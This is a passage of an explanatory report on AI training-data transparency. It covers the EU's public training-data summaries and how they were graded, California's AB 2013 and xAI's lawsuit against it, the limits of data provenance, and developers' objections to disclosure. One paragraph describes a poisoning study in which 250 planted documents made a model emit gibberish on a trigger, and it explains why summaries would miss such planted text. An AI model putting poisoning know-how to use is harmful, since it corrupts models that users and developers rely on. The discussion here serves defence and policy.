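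A summary can get high grades while disclosing little about the data. Bria AI reported training its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data and got a B+ and an A. The form allows a company that uses only licensed data to disclose very little, and doesn't require it to name the data's owners. A summary may also cover only part of a model's training. The Polish project SpeakLeash built Bielik by fine-tuning a model from Mistral, a French company, and had to describe only the data it added. Readers have to rely on Mistral for information about the rest.

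Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the January grades, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that none of the providers had listed the websites they crawled, although the form asks for them. Mistral had not named its crawlers, so website owners did not know which ones to block. Microsoft wrote only that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content.

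Most providers named Common Crawl but not the crawls they had used. A website owner who knew the crawls could look up whether they contained her pages, but not whether the provider's filters had then removed them. Dolma 3's filters removed more than 96% of pages.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 training-data summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives other large companies' models similar grades. Smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got the best grades.

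California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists twelve points that developers must cover, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted work or personal information, and when the developer first used them. The law requires a "high-level summary" but does not define how detailed it must be. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the ruling did not settle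 whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the campaign group CAIDP, in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected a decision later in 2026.

### What a known origin leaves open

A reader can learn from a licence or a link where a text came from, but not whether it is true. The Common Pile includes Foodista, a recipe site that its users maintain, and the comments readers leave there. If someone had written on the site that death caps are safe once cooked, the false claim would still have a valid licence and a known source.

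Relying on expired copyrights also favours old text. A medical textbook from the 1920s may have a named author and a respected publisher and still recommend treatments that doctors now know to be dangerous. A developer can at least use its date to exclude it from the training data for a medical chatbot.

A licence also does not show that a person wrote the text. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange posts up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and some contributors may have pasted in a chatbot's answers. Its transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of video come from speech-recognition software, so they may contain words that nobody said.

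Summaries are even less useful against planted text. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, to make a model produce gibberish on cue. If a provider uses ten trillion tokens of public text, the EU's threshold for naming a dataset is about 700,000 times that amount. A list of domains would not help much either. If an attacker posted comments on popular sites, the list would show only ordinary names. If the attacker used obscure sites, most would probably be among the 90% of domains that providers may omit. Hashes can confirm that a file has not changed since the curator saved it, but not that it was harmless then.

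### What records are good for, and what developers object to

Records of where data came from become more useful once somebody has found a problem in it. When Stanford researchers reported abuse images in LAION-5B in 2023, nobody could tell which other companies had trained on it. Under the EU's current rules, a provider that had relied heavily on LAION-5B would have to name it, and regulators would know whom to question. A provider that also kept a record for each item could delete everything from a bad source before training its next model, though it could not recall copies of the old one. The AI Accountability Lab found that providers rarely explain what they do when someone takes down a public dataset they have used.

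Auditors can also use records to decide where to look. An auditor who knew that an attacker had controlled a particular site could search for its pages instead of relying on a random sample. This search requires records of individual pages, which the EU's summaries do not include, but an auditor can still use a summary to identify which developers to ask for those records.

Targeted questions from a regulator can get results. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spent two years examining how ten large AI developers handle personal data. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that all ten, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made or promised improvements. Many of these were to explanations and legal assessments, so they are not evidence that anyone cleaned the training data.

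EleutherAI argues that because some companies warn that their models could help people design weapons, outsiders should be able to check how those companies filter weapons-related material from their training data. Regulators can also hold a company to a public statement, since they can fine it for false or incomplete answers to a formal request.

Developers object that disclosure would give away trade secrets, because competitors could copy how they choose and clean their data. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the exact mixture of data private. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models to find a good mixture for Olmo 3, and a competitor could save that expense by copying the result. But the EU does not ask for the mixture. The argument is weaker for a list of websites, which competitors can usually crawl themselves, although knowing which sites a successful company favoured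 would have some value.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage disclosure as much as competition does. EleutherAI reports that researchers at some companies said lawsuits had prevented them from publishing work about training data. A company that names its sources may give copyright owners evidence against it. The EU intended the summaries to help owners enforce their rights, so a better form could not remove this risk.

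The first summaries came mostly from small teams and open projects, months before OpenAI and Google published theirs, which weakens another objection, that of cost. The small teams did have a slight advantage, because someone who trains mainly on public datasets can link to existing documentation, while a large company may have to gather details of many private deals and crawls. Some of that work is overdue anyway. The ICO found that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Those developers would have to examine their data before they could describe it accurately.
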